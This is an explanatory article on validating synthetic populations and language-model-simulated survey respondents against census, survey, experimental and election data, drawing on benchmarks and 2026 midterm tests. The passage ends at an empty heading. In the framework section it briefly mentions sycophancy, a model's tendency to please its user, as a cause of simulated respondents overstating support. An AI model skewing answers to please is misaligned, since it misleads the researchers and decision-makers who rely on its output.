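# Validating simulated and generated social data against real data

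## Synthetic populations and what it means to validate them

A synthetic population is a set of computer-generated people, households or records meant to stand for a real population. Transport planners use synthetic populations to simulate travel household by household. Statistical offices release them in place of confidential files, and social scientists and pollsters now question simulated people before, or instead of, real ones. *Animarium* (2026), the technical report of a project that generates such populations for Italy, defines them as simulated individuals who, taken together, have the same statistics as the real population, as far as those statistics are known. Validation tests whether a generated population meets this definition, and in which respects.

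Validating a synthetic population means comparing it with reference data, which may come from a census, a survey or an archive of past experiments. Most synthetic people do not correspond to particular real people, so the comparison usually tests whether the population reproduces patterns that researchers have established in real data, such as how incomes are distributed, how voting varies with age, how much rewording a question shifts the answers, or how a trend develops over ten years.

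A marginal distribution describes how often each value of one variable occurs, ignoring all other variables. For example, 60% of a district's households own a car. A joint distribution describes how often each combination of values occurs, such as how many households consist of one person and own a car. The word "marginal" comes from printed tables, which show totals in the margins and counts for each combination in the interior. Many different joint distributions can have the same marginal distributions.

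### Populations built from census tables

Statistical offices often publish the margins of a cross-table for a small area (the totals for each variable) but not the cells inside it. In the United States, according to *A Beginner's Guide To Creating Small-Area Cross-Tabulations* (Kurban, Gallagher and colleagues, 2011), individual census records are available only for areas of at least 100,000 residents, while for a single neighbourhood the census gives the distribution of single variables and a few selected cross-tables. The usual way to estimate the missing cells is iterative proportional fitting (IPF), which Fienberg, in *An Iterative Procedure for Estimation in Contingency Tables*, credits to Deming and Stephan in 1940. IPF needs the small area's margins, called the targets, and a "seed", which is a complete cross-table from a sample of real records, typically from a larger surrounding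 area.

Suppose a census tract has 400 households. The published tables show that 100 have two or more members and 300 have one, and that 240 own a car and 160 do not. No table combines household size with car ownership for this tract, but a sample of 100 households from the surrounding region records both. One pass of IPF takes the table of household size by car ownership from that sample and scales its rows, then its columns, to match the tract's totals.

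| Households | Seed: car | Seed: no car | Rows scaled: car | Rows scaled: no car | Columns scaled: car | Columns scaled: no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more people | 40 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 96 | 16 |
| One person | 20 | 30 | 120 | 180 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 200 | 200 | 240 | 160 |

The row step doubles the row for larger households, because the sample has 50 of them and the tract has 100. It multiplies the one-person row by six, because the sample has 50 such households and the tract has 300. The row totals are now right, but the table has 200 car-owning households and the census counted 240. The column step therefore multiplies the "car" column by 1.2 and the "no car" column by 0.8. This corrects the column totals but changes the row totals to 112 and 288. The procedure repeats both steps, with smaller discrepancies after each pass, until the discrepancies are negligible.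 In this example, the final table has about 86 larger households with a car and 14 without, and about 154 one-person households with a car and 146 without.

Both margins now match the census by construction, but the 86 comes from the sample. Any number from 0 to 100 in that cell would be consistent with both sets of census totals. Scaling whole rows and columns preserves the seed's odds ratio. In the sample, the odds of owning a car are six times as high for larger households as for people living alone (40 to 10 against 20 to 30), and they are still six times as high at the end. IPF in effect applies the region's association to the tract. Kurban and colleagues point out that the accuracy of the result depends on how closely the small area resembles the larger one in this respect. In a student quarter, for example, the estimate could be badly off even though every total matched the census.

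If a combination of categories never occurs in the seed sample, its count stays at zero however many times the procedure multiplies it. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) therefore lists as one of the method's requirements that every combination of the fitted categories appear at least once in the sample.

Beckman, Baggerly and McKay (1996), in *Creating synthetic baseline populations*, added the second step, which turns a table of estimated counts into a population. *Synthetic Population Techniques in Activity-Based Research* notes that the literature generally cites them as the first to generate synthetic populations in this way. They used summary tables from the 1990 US census as targets and the census's public sample of individual records, about 5% of households, as the seed. They fitted the proportions for each neighbourhood, then drew households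 from the sample according to those proportions. Each drawn household is a copy of a real record, so it also includes attributes that were not fitted. These suit the neighbourhood only to the extent that the fitted attributes predict them. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (2026), which describes each person by eight attributes from age to number of cars, still presents IPF as a common choice.

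### Records released to protect privacy

Statistical agencies generate synthetic records for a different reason. They already hold the complete joint distribution in real people's files but cannot publish it. In 1993 the statistician Donald Rubin proposed replacing every value in such a file with one drawn from a statistical model. *It does what it says on the tin* (Raab, 2026) reviews the later history of this idea.

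The US Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta is a large working example. It is built from the Survey of Income and Program Participation, a household survey, linked to tax and benefit records for roughly 783,000 people. *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) explains how bureau staff create a version they can release. They take the variables in sequence, estimate from the confidential data how each depends on earlier ones, and replace each real value with a random draw from the estimated distribution. They run the process four times to produce four files, so that users can see how much a result depends on the random draws.

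Synthetic data preserve only the relationships that the modellers included in their models, and only as accurately as those models describe them. For example, the modellers modelled the level of earnings in each year given the previous year's level, but did not directly model the change between years. The models also did not include variables that users later merge in from outside sources. The US Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page says that checking every relationship against the confidential file is not feasible, and urges researchers not to publish until bureau staff have rerun the analysis on the real records.

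Raab proposes a more transparent arrangement that uses IPF. The data holder decides in advance which cross-tables the synthetic file should preserve, coarsens their counts so that nobody can work back to an individual, and fits the file to them. Users then know which associations to expect in the file. Raab demonstrates the method on eleven variables for 51,064 heads of household in Edinburgh, from the 1901 census. Many British data holders prefer low-fidelity data, a more cautious option that preserves at most the marginal distribution of each variable. Researchers can use such data to write and debug an analysis program, but not to study relationships between variables, such as a link between education and earnings, because the data don't preserve them.

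### Agent-based models

An agent-based model need not start from records of real people. The modeller specifies a set of agents and their rules of behaviour, has a computer apply the rules repeatedly, and observes what develops. The standard example is the model in *Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1969). Its inputs are the ratio of two groups in the population, how many neighbours of their own group people demand, and the size of the neighbourhood they consider. People who are dissatisfied move, and the output is a map of who lives where. In many versions of the model, the two groups separate almost completely even if people demand that only about a third of their neighbours belong to their own group.

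A model like Schelling's matches real data by construction only where the modeller has copied in a number, such as a city's actual group ratio. Schelling fitted nothing, and *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) is presented as an abstract study. Because the model produces segregation that was not an input, any resemblance to a real city is more informative than matching margins in a population built by iterative proportional fitting (IPF). The resemblance is still limited evidence about causes, since quite different rules of behaviour can produce the same overall degree of segregation.

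### People simulated by language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. If a prompt describes a person and then asks a survey question, the continuation, either text or a ticked option, can serve as that person's answer. A model prompted this way is a synthetic respondent. *Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the goal that the output should be usable as if researchers had collected it from human subjects. It cites a study by Park and colleagues that built 1,052 digital twins, which are synthetic respondents each modelled on one real person. Park and colleagues interviewed every participant for one to two hours and put the transcript into the prompt.

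Simulated people can also affect one another. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Schelling's segregation problem on the map of Chicago. It used the 2010 census to construct 241 types of household, and from these 19,235 weighted agents representing about 2.65 million residents in 781 census tracts. At each of 15 steps, a language model receives a household's profile and information about its neighbourhood, then decides whether the household stays or moves, and gives a reason. These decisions change the neighbourhoods, and the next round of prompts includes the updated information.

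In work of this kind, the descriptions of simulated people can match real data by construction. Zhang and colleagues' software, for instance, can use IPF to match a pool of simulated people to census margins. There is no such guarantee that their answers and decisions will match real data. In *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research*, Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) see this as a break with earlier synthetic data. Older generators aimed to resemble a particular original dataset, whereas developers train language models to predict text, so any resemblance to a given survey is a by-product. Researchers have to establish that resemblance for each use, often without access to the model's training text.

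*Using Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Survey Data for Geographically Explicit Population Synthesis* (2026) combines two of these methods by feeding health-survey answers from language models into IPF, producing about 4.4 million synthetic adults for Colorado and 2.2 million for Mississippi. Age, sex, race, income and education follow the census tables for each tract, while smoking, diabetes and depression come from the generated survey answers. Fitting guarantees only the first group of attributes, but the two groups look the same in a synthetic person's record.

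### Tuning and testing

Tuning means adjusting a model until its output agrees with some set of real data. Testing means comparing the output with held-out data, which are real data not used in the adjustment. Only testing gives evidence about patterns the model wasn't adjusted to reproduce. In the tract above, finding 240 car-owning households in the synthetic population shows only that the software works.

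Testing the interior of such a table requires knowing the true interior. Beckman and colleagues assembled artificial census tracts from sample records to compare the synthetic joint distribution of household size and vehicles with the real one. Kurban and colleagues took four areas near Chicago for which they had the full table of house values by number of children in public school, and treated everything except the margins as unknown. They caution that their margins and seed came from the same data source, which makes the task easier than it is in ordinary use.

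*SOCIOVERSE2* contains an example of each practice. One of its simulations follows opinion on social media during three American controversies, including the MeToo movement, using data from two periods of about a week for each. Zhang and colleagues chose the parameters of the simulation's opinion rules using the first period and report results from the second. This is a proper separation, although a second week of the same controversy is an easier test than a new controversy would be. The Chicago simulation, by contrast, takes its households from the 2010 census, starts each run from the 2010 map with a random 15% of households displaced, and is compared with the segregation of 2010. The comparison can show whether the simulated city returns to a pattern it started close to, but not whether it could reach that pattern from a different starting point.

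With language models, tuning easily goes unnoticed. A researcher who rewrites a prompt because the answers did not resemble a survey has tuned the simulation to that survey, even though no parameter has changed. The model may also have been trained on the survey's published results, a problem known as leakage, in which case the survey data were never held out.

### Fit, diversity and stability

Validation covers at least three properties, and a synthetic population can do well on one and poorly on another. Fit is how closely a synthetic pattern matches the real one. Diversity is whether the synthetic people differ from one another as much as real people do, and in the same ways. Stability is how little the results change when someone repeats the simulation or alters an incidental choice, such as the order of the answer options. Real people's answers also vary from day to day, so the standard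 for stability is human variation rather than identical results.

Suppose 60% of a town's residents support a new bypass, with every age group divided. A simulation in which all the older residents support it and all the younger ones oppose it could also produce 60%, giving good fit on that figure but very poor diversity. Anthis and colleagues warn of a similar problem in simulations that include many social groups but portray each as uniform. Another simulation might report 35% on every run, which is stable but wrong. Stability is also a question for older methods, because two populations drawn from the same IPF table contain different households. Kurban and colleagues expect the resulting error to matter most in small areas.

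These questions are about accuracy rather than plausibility. An answer is plausible if a real person might have given it. For validation, it is accurate if such answers are about as common in the simulated data as in reality and come from the same sorts of people. A household of two without a car is plausible in any tract, but examining one such household can't show whether the tract has 14 of them or 60. Many simulations of interacting agents have nonetheless been judged by how believable they seem, a practice Larooij and Törnberg criticise in their review of the field.

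Anthis and colleagues use the word "alienness" for simulation results that match human behaviour on the surface but come from a process nothing like a human one. Such a simulation could reproduce a known survey result very well and still go wrong as soon as the circumstances changed.

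## Deciding which real patterns the data must reproduce

No synthetic population reproduces every pattern in the real one, nor does any use require it to. Before comparing the two, researchers have to decide which patterns matter for their purpose. A simulated survey may be accurate enough to estimate how many people support a proposal, but useless for finding out who they are or why they support it.

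An electricity supplier might plan a cheaper overnight tariff to encourage households to charge their electric cars then. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tariff to illustrate its validation framework. The supplier might first ask synthetic respondents about the tariff, using prompts that describe each respondent's housing, income and cars. It could use the answers in five ways, each of which needs different evidence.

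| Use of the simulated survey | What must match real data | Real data needed for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate overall support | The share of households giving each answer | A survey that put the same question to the same population |
| Compare groups | The answers within each group, and the difference between groups | A survey with enough respondents in every group |
| Explain support | The associations between support and other variables, such as having a home charger | A survey that recorded all these variables for the same people |
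| Predict the effect of a price change | The direction and size of the change in answers | An experiment that showed different prices to randomly chosen households |
| Predict actual behaviour | When households charge their cars, and how far the tariff changes this | Held-out meter readings |

### From overall support to actual behaviour

Matching the overall share is the least demanding of these tests, and even a close match can mislead because errors can cancel. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, give an example whose figures could describe support for the tariff in a town where half the households rent and half own their homes. If 30% of renters and 70% of owners support the tariff, overall support is 50%. In the simulation, 70% of households rent, and support is ten points too high in both groups, at 40% and 80%. The simulated total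 is 52%, close to the real 50%. If the supplier then corrects only the share of renters, the estimate rises to 60%.

That simulation would still be right about the difference between the groups, which is 40 points in both the real and the simulated data. Suppose that in another simulation, half of each group supports the tariff. Its overall figure is exactly right, but it shows no difference between renters and owners. The supplier could use the first simulation only to compare groups and the second only to estimate the total.

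Kutzner and colleagues recommend deciding which groups to compare before looking at any synthetic data. They suggest defining groups by what limits people's choices. For this tariff, access to a private charging point probably matters more than standard demographic categories. The real survey must also include enough people from each group, since thirty respondents are too few to show convincingly whether a simulation is right about that group.

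To explain support for the tariff, the supplier needs the joint distribution. Suppose half of all households have a home charger and half support the tariff. In the real data these might be the same households, while in the simulation the two attributes might be unrelated. Both percentages would match, but a regression of support on charger ownership would give a slope of one in the real data and zero in the simulated data. An association can also be too strong, and Kutzner and colleagues count relationships that are tidier than the human ones as a failure. Even a correct association would not show that having a charger causes people to support the tariff.

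A survey conducted at one price cannot test a prediction about another price, so the supplier needs an experiment for that. How accurate the simulation must be depends on the decision. Hou and Wang point out that a simulation that doubled every effect would still rank the effects correctly. The supplier could use such a simulation to choose which of several discounts to try on real households, but would badly overestimate how much demand would move to the night.

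Predicting behaviour requires different evidence, because people often do not do what they say they will (the intention–behaviour gap). *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive for simulating customers' answers about new products. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, the method reproduced human rankings of purchase intent at about 90% of the reliability that people show when asked again. This is good evidence that it reproduces stated intentions, but only sales data could show whether it predicts purchases.

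Kutzner and colleagues give reasons why the gap is likely to be a problem for language models. In a study they cite, believing misinformation was almost perfectly linked to sharing it among simulated respondents, but only moderately among humans. Real households may also ignore a good tariff because they have never heard of it or do not understand it, and models trained to be helpful are poor at imitating such people. A simulation could therefore overestimate how many households will switch. They would check its predicted charging times against meter data for each type of household, and would require the predictions to be at least as good as assuming that each type keeps to its usual pattern. To their knowledge, researchers have so far compared synthetic samples with behaviour only in laboratory tasks and economic games.

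### Algorithmic fidelity, an early set of criteria

An influential early list of criteria comes from Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, which the journal *Political Analysis* published in 2023. They gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, short first-person descriptions of thousands of real American survey participants, and had it answer as those people. They called the result a "silicon sample". Their term "algorithmic fidelity" means how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria as a minimum:

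- Social science Turing test: people cannot distinguish the generated answers from human ones.
- Backward continuity: people who read an answer can infer key facts about the description behind it, such as the person's party.
- Forward continuity: the answer follows naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- Pattern correspondence: the answers contain the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as comparable human data.

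To test the first criterion, Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people judge lists of four words describing Republicans or Democrats. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists. The researchers looked for repeated support for their criteria across data sources, measures and groups. They set no numerical thresholds because suitable statistics vary with the data and the discipline.

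The first three criteria mainly test whether an answer is plausible for the person described. A simulation of the tariff survey could meet all three and still put support at 80% when it is really 50%. Pattern correspondence is closer to what the supplier needs, but it covers so many patterns that a model can do well overall and fail on the one that matters. In the 2020 election data, GPT-3's choice of candidate matched the real participant's vote in 89% of cases, but among independents who leaned towards neither party it matched in only 53%, little better than chance. Argyle and colleagues note that other research also finds these voters hard to predict. That explains the failure, but the sample would still be useless to a campaign studying undecided voters.

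### Frameworks that start from the use

Later frameworks link each test to a purpose. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of validity. Predictive validity is how well a synthetic answer matches the same person's real answer, which matters for filling in missing answers. Distributional validity concerns the average, spread and shape of the answers. Substantive validity concerns the relationships a researcher intends to analyse, such as differences between age groups or countries. The supplier would need predictive validity only if it wanted to approach particular households.

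Kutzner and colleagues divide the checks more finely, into averages, spread, reactions to wording and context, relationships between variables, and experimental effects. Their framework differs from the others in using observed behaviour as the main criterion for predicting what people will do. It accepts survey answers as the target when the subject is opinion or experience itself. Hou and Wang add that if the supplier wants to publish a margin of error, a 95% confidence interval should contain the true population figure in about 95% of repeated studies. Good average accuracy does not guarantee this.

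Hou and Wang also counted what the 27 studies in their review tested. Of these, 23 examined marginal distributions and 19 examined differences between subgroups, but only five examined joint structure and two examined the coverage of confidence intervals, with some studies counted more than once. There is therefore much more published evidence about estimating shares and comparing groups than about explaining why people hold a view. SSDataBench is one of the few exceptions, a benchmark that covers associations and sequences of life events as well as single variables.

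Researchers differ on how much evidence exploratory work needs. Anthis and colleagues think simulations can already be used cautiously in pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false ones. Kutzner and colleagues think that even for exploration, averages, spread and reactions to wording should fall within the human range for every relevant group. Which standard is better depends on the pilot. If the supplier only wants a list of possible objections to discuss with real customers, a false lead does little harm. If it wants to choose between two descriptions of the tariff, the pilot is useful only if the simulated households react to wording as real ones do.

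Anthis and colleagues organise their framework around causes of failure: a lack of diversity, "alienness", bias against particular groups, poor generalisation to new circumstances, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to please its user. Sycophancy could make simulated households welcome almost any tariff. Comparing their answers with a real survey would show the excess support but not its cause, so the list is more useful for repairing a simulation than for deciding whether to trust it.

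### The Artificial Societies Benchmark

*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, September 2026) presents eleven tests, from which researchers can choose those that suit the study they plan. All its authors are affiliated with Artificial Societies, the company that funded the work. The company also employs several of Kutzner's co-authors and paid for the working time of the others. It sells synthetic research, so it has a commercial interest in what counts as adequate validation. However, the benchmark team tested general-purpose models from other developers, released its code and results, and reported many failures.

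| Domain | Test | Comparison between human and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Repeated questions | How often people give the same answer twice |
| Internal validity | Linked questions | How often answers conflict, such as rating two events together as likelier than one alone |
| Internal validity | Paraphrased questions | How often an equivalent wording changes the answer |
| Internal validity | Perturbed surveys | How far changes in order, labels or wording shift the answers |
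| Construct validity | Item covariance | How closely answers to questions about the same trait go together |
| Construct validity | Independent criteria | How strongly a score relates to a separate measure of the same people |
| Construct validity | Distinct constructs | How clearly the answers separate different traits |
| External validity | Response distributions | How often each answer occurs |
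| External validity | Groups and individuals | How answers vary between groups, and what each person answered |
| External validity | Experimental effects | How far a treatment changes the answers, and in which direction |
| External validity | Latent structure | How questions cluster into underlying dimensions |

Chidichimo and colleagues use "internal validity" to describe how respondents answer questions, although in research on experiments the term usually refers to whether a study has correctly identified a cause. On repeated personality questions, for example, seven of the nine models were more consistent than people, which counts against the models.

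The twenty human data sources include national surveys, panels that follow the same people over time, personality questionnaires and experiments. For most tasks, the researchers took up to 512 participants and gave each model the question and any profile information the task allowed, but withheld the person's real answer. The nine models included proprietary systems, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3.8-27B. Few sources can support every test. Seventeen groups of related studies gave estimates for response distributions, but only nine did for experimental effects and five for latent structure.

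Chidichimo and colleagues report a scorecard with a separate result for each test and dataset rather than setting a universal pass mark, and they leave researchers to judge the results that matter for their study. Anyone claiming that synthetic and human data are equivalent must specify an acceptable difference in advance. The supplier could use these tests when the purpose is to estimate support, compare groups, explain support or predict how answers change with price, but they would not be enough when the purpose is to predict behaviour. Only one of the twenty sources, the NetHealth panel, includes course grades and readings from wearable devices, and Chidichimo and colleagues say that correlations with such records do not establish that a simulation can predict what people will do.

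The benchmark mainly shows that a model can do well on one test and badly on another. Qwen had the smallest distribution error of the nine models on a questionnaire from SAPA, an online personality project, but the highest contradiction rate on another personality dataset. The researchers counted a contradiction when someone agreed with both a statement and its opposite, or disagreed with both. Qwen did this about 24% of the time, compared with about 8% for humans. A researcher who chose Qwen for its low distribution error would therefore have the model least suited to studying how answers fit together.

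The two results come from different questionnaires and different participants, so differences in the data may explain some of the contrast. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues avoid this problem by applying several tests to the same answers. They used profiles of 10,935 participants in a European Union survey to simulate general attitudes to artificial intelligence and digital technology, on a scale from 1 to 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to individuals' real answers than GPT-4.1 mini, with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.54 against 0.60. But Claude's answers had only 54% of the real spread, measured by standard deviation, while GPT's had 85%. Claude's country averages also correlated more strongly with the real ones, at 0.70 compared with 0.48 for GPT.

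### Whether to combine the results into one score

A single summary score would let the supplier, which has to choose one model, rank the candidates without studying eleven separate results. Developers could also use the score to see whether a new version was better than the last.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues reject a universal score because the weights would be arbitrary and the total could hide trade-offs. In their own results, Claude would rank ahead of GPT if the score gave most weight to individual accuracy, but behind it if the score gave most weight to spread. The right weights depend on how the data will be used. A supplier studying how divided its customers are would want different weights from one comparing countries.

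Averaging can also hide the worst failures. In one of the benchmark's tasks, Gemma, an open-weight model, gave every simulated person the same probability on 28 of 60 questions about the weather. Correlation is undefined when answers don't vary, so these questions drop out of the average. Unless the score includes a separate penalty for missing results, one of the model's most serious defects doesn't lower it.

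Ranking models makes more sense once the use is fixed. If the supplier only wants to know how a discount changes people's answers, it can rank models by their error on comparable experiments. Even the best model may not be good enough. Qwen came first on the SAPA distributions with an average total variation distance of 0.38, meaning that on average 38% of its answers would have to move to another option to match the human ones. Simple statistical samples drawn from other participants' answers had a distance of about 0.05.

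## Choosing the real data and deciding how close is close enough

Suppose support for the overnight tariff is 48% in a simulated survey and 46% in a real one. Whether that is a good result depends on who answered the real survey, whether the model had already seen its findings, how close a simple guess would have come, and how large an error the supplier can accept. Researchers should settle all of this before they look at the synthetic answers, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the comparison in which the simulation does best.

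### Representative reference data

Reference data have to represent the population that the synthetic people stand for. Researchers usually ensure this by choosing respondents at random from the whole population, as Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, does for its American Trends Panel. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members sampled for a February 2026 survey took part, or 87%. But the cumulative response rate, which also counts people who never joined the panel or later dropped out, was only 3%. Pollsters weight the answers to correct for known differences between participants and everyone else, such as age or education. They can't correct for unmeasured differences, so even a very good reference survey is only an estimate.

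Many cheaper surveys are opt-in, meaning that people sign up for them, usually for small payments. Keeter (2024), in *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, examines an opt-in poll that may have misled the public about Holocaust denial among young Americans. If researchers used such a poll as reference data, a simulation could pass by reproducing the poll's error, and a more accurate one would fail.

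Opt-in surveys are also open to automated fraud. Pew Research Center calculates that someone with five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could make $30,000 a month. Members of Pew's own panel have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month, so a cheat there could earn about $22. Pew's reviewers sorted bogus answers to open-ended questions into categories, including "probable AI" for answers with phrases such as "As an AI". Testing a language model against a survey with many such answers partly means comparing it with another model's output.

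Reference data are occasionally fabricated. In October 2026 an American firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted making up survey data. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the firm called this an experiment to expose weaknesses in the polling industry. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that several major aggregators, including *The New York Times*, had picked up the firm's numbers, and that one later removed 17 of the firm's polls. The firm confessed after another aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, investigated its raw data, which is a good reason to prefer reference surveys whose individual records are available.

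The real and simulated surveys should also use the same question and be run at about the same time. If electricity prices rose sharply between the two, real households might change their minds about the tariff, and the comparison would count that change as an error in the simulation.

### Sampling noise

Even a perfectly random sample differs from its population by chance. Suppose a question has five possible answers, each of which 20% of the population would choose, and 500 people answer it. The share choosing any one answer has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or about 0.018. The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times that, or 0.014. Over the five answers, these average errors add up to 0.071. Total variation distance is half that sum, so the sample will differ from the population by about 0.036 on average by chance alone.

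A second sample of 500 has its own errors, so two such samples differ from each other by √2 times as much, or about 0.05.

| People in each sample | Average distance between a sample and the truth | Average distance between two samples |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 |

A simulation that comes within 0.05 of a 500-person survey is about as close to it as another real survey of the same size would be. Demanding a smaller distance makes little sense unless the reference sample is larger. Sampling error is greater for small groups. If the 500 respondents include only 50 pensioners, their answers will typically be 0.11 from those of all pensioners, and a simulation of pensioners could appear to fail for that reason alone.

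Weighting also adds noise. Pew gives a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for its 5,119 respondents, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4. The survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750 people.

Simulated samples contain sampling noise too. Researchers can easily reduce it by generating more people, but this doesn't reduce systematic error. When Morris, Leff and Enns increased their sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

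A researcher who treats 100,000 simulated answers like 100,000 interviews will report a tiny margin of error that usually misses the true figure. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses real survey data to find how many simulated answers to include so that, averaged over questions, the margins of error cover the truth as often as they should. That number indicates how many real respondents the simulation is worth. As a rough illustration, a simulation that typically misses by 5 points on yes-or-no questions is worth about 100 people, however many answers it generates, because a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 5 points.

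### Held-out questions and people

The data researchers hold out determines what they can learn from a test. Suppose the supplier tunes its prompts on half the households in its survey and tests them on the other half. Good results would show that the simulation works for new households answering the same question about the same tariff. To find out whether it also works for a new tariff, the supplier has to hold out all the answers about one tariff.

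Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, similarly distinguish predicting held-out participants from predicting held-out experiments. They point out that many researchers go further and validate a model on one task in order to use it on another. For instance, some have argued that a model that reproduces the main results of trust games is suitable for studying human trust more broadly. This may be true, but reproducing those results provides no statistical guarantee of it.

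*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) shows how much work it takes to keep the data used to build digital twins separate from the data used to test them. The 1,052 participants talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, completed a personality questionnaire, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The researchers built some twins from the interviews, some from the survey answers, and some from both.

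When a twin is built from survey answers, its prompt must not contain the answer it has to predict, so Park and colleagues removed each tested question from the prompt. For the personality questionnaire, they removed every question about the trait they were testing. The interviews were harder because participants might have answered a survey question in conversation. The researchers screened all 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions and dropped 27 survey questions that had a close match in the interview.

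Even so, the interviews state the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and give some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. This is acceptable, since the purpose of an interview is to learn about the person, but it means the twins' accuracy depends on what the interview covered. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth conducting if the task concerned exercise.

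The sample was also somewhat unrepresentative. Only 2.3% of participants had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%. This matters little for comparing each twin with its own participant, but it matters for any claim about Americans in general.

### Leakage and predictions made in advance

Removing an answer from the prompt does not prevent leakage. If a model reproduces results that were in its training data, researchers can't tell whether it has simulated the respondents or recalled the figures. Some statistical methods that use synthetic answers formally require that there be no leakage.

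Unpublished data offer some protection against memorisation. Researchers have to apply for access to the answers Park and colleagues collected, so a model is unlikely to have memorised any one participant's answers. But it may have learned how common each answer is from decades of published GSS results, and that would help it guess what participants said.

Another defence is to ask new questions. In December 2025 Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, invited pollsters and market researchers to submit questions. It put the questions to 2,000 American adults and had a language model predict the same people's answers from their demographic traits. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* concludes that the model failed to replicate the patterns in people's answers to both political and non-political questions.

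Morris and colleagues' simulated survey came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Memory could explain this difference, but so could the amount written about Trump's supporters and opponents, which would help a model simulate them. Comparing two good results with the worst of many also exaggerates the difference.

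The best protection is to record a prediction before anyone knows the outcome. No training text can then contain the answer, and nobody can adjust the prompt to fit it. Elections suit this kind of test because they have a fixed date and an official result, which has no sampling noise. But they are easier to simulate than most subjects, because few others attract so much polling and commentary.

### The 2026 midterm elections

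Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* describes such a test on 14 competitive US Senate races. For each state, the company's researchers drew 1,000 descriptions of people from a detailed population model fitted to the 2024 election results and national party identification figures. GPT-6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, then estimated how each person was likely to vote. The researchers froze these forecasts five weeks before election day. They later compared both the forecasts and the polling averages from the freeze date with preliminary results.

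| | Synthetic forecast | Polling average |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean | 5.7 points too Republican | 3.8 points too Republican |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. An error of 8 points in the margin means an error of about 4 points in each party's vote share.

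Much of the error came from the average lean. Without it, the typical error would have been about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. Because the lean affects every state, the 14 races are not independent tests, so this one election can't establish how large the difference usually is. The simulated voters got the direction of most differences between groups right but understated the size of those differences. Their largest errors were among young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

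Verasight has a commercial interest in concluding that human surveys are better. It also chose which simulation to test, and another might have done better. But it froze the forecasts, so it could not adjust them to the result, and it compared them with polls from the same date rather than with later, probably better ones.

Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, examined the final polls of five organisations in six of the closest Senate races. The average error in the margin ranged from 2.10 points for the *New York Times*/Siena polls to 7.15 points for Emerson's, although not every organisation had polled all six races. These are averages of absolute errors in a smaller set of races, so they are not directly comparable with Verasight's figures. However, they show how much a simulation's measured accuracy can depend on which pollster's data it is compared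 with.

This is a difficulty for a second study of the midterms. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) simulated voters in the elections to the House of Representatives. They gave these voters biographies and memories of major events, gave some of them news to consider, and took the model through steps based on research into how people answer survey questions. The simulated voters favoured the Democrats by 18.7 points, against 8.7 in the polling average.

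That ten-point gap is between the simulation and the polls, not the election result. In the Senate races that Stevenson examined, every polling error of more than 5 points understated the Democrats' performance. If the House polls had the same fault, the simulation was less than ten points out. Jonaitis and colleagues also report that adding the biographies, memories and news to demographic details moved the estimates towards the Democrats, which was the right direction. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the estimates ended up so far beyond the polls.

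The two simulations also seem to have erred in opposite directions, though they covered different elections and used different reference data. Researchers therefore can't correct for bias by assuming that language models favour one party and subtracting a fixed amount.

### Human repeat agreement

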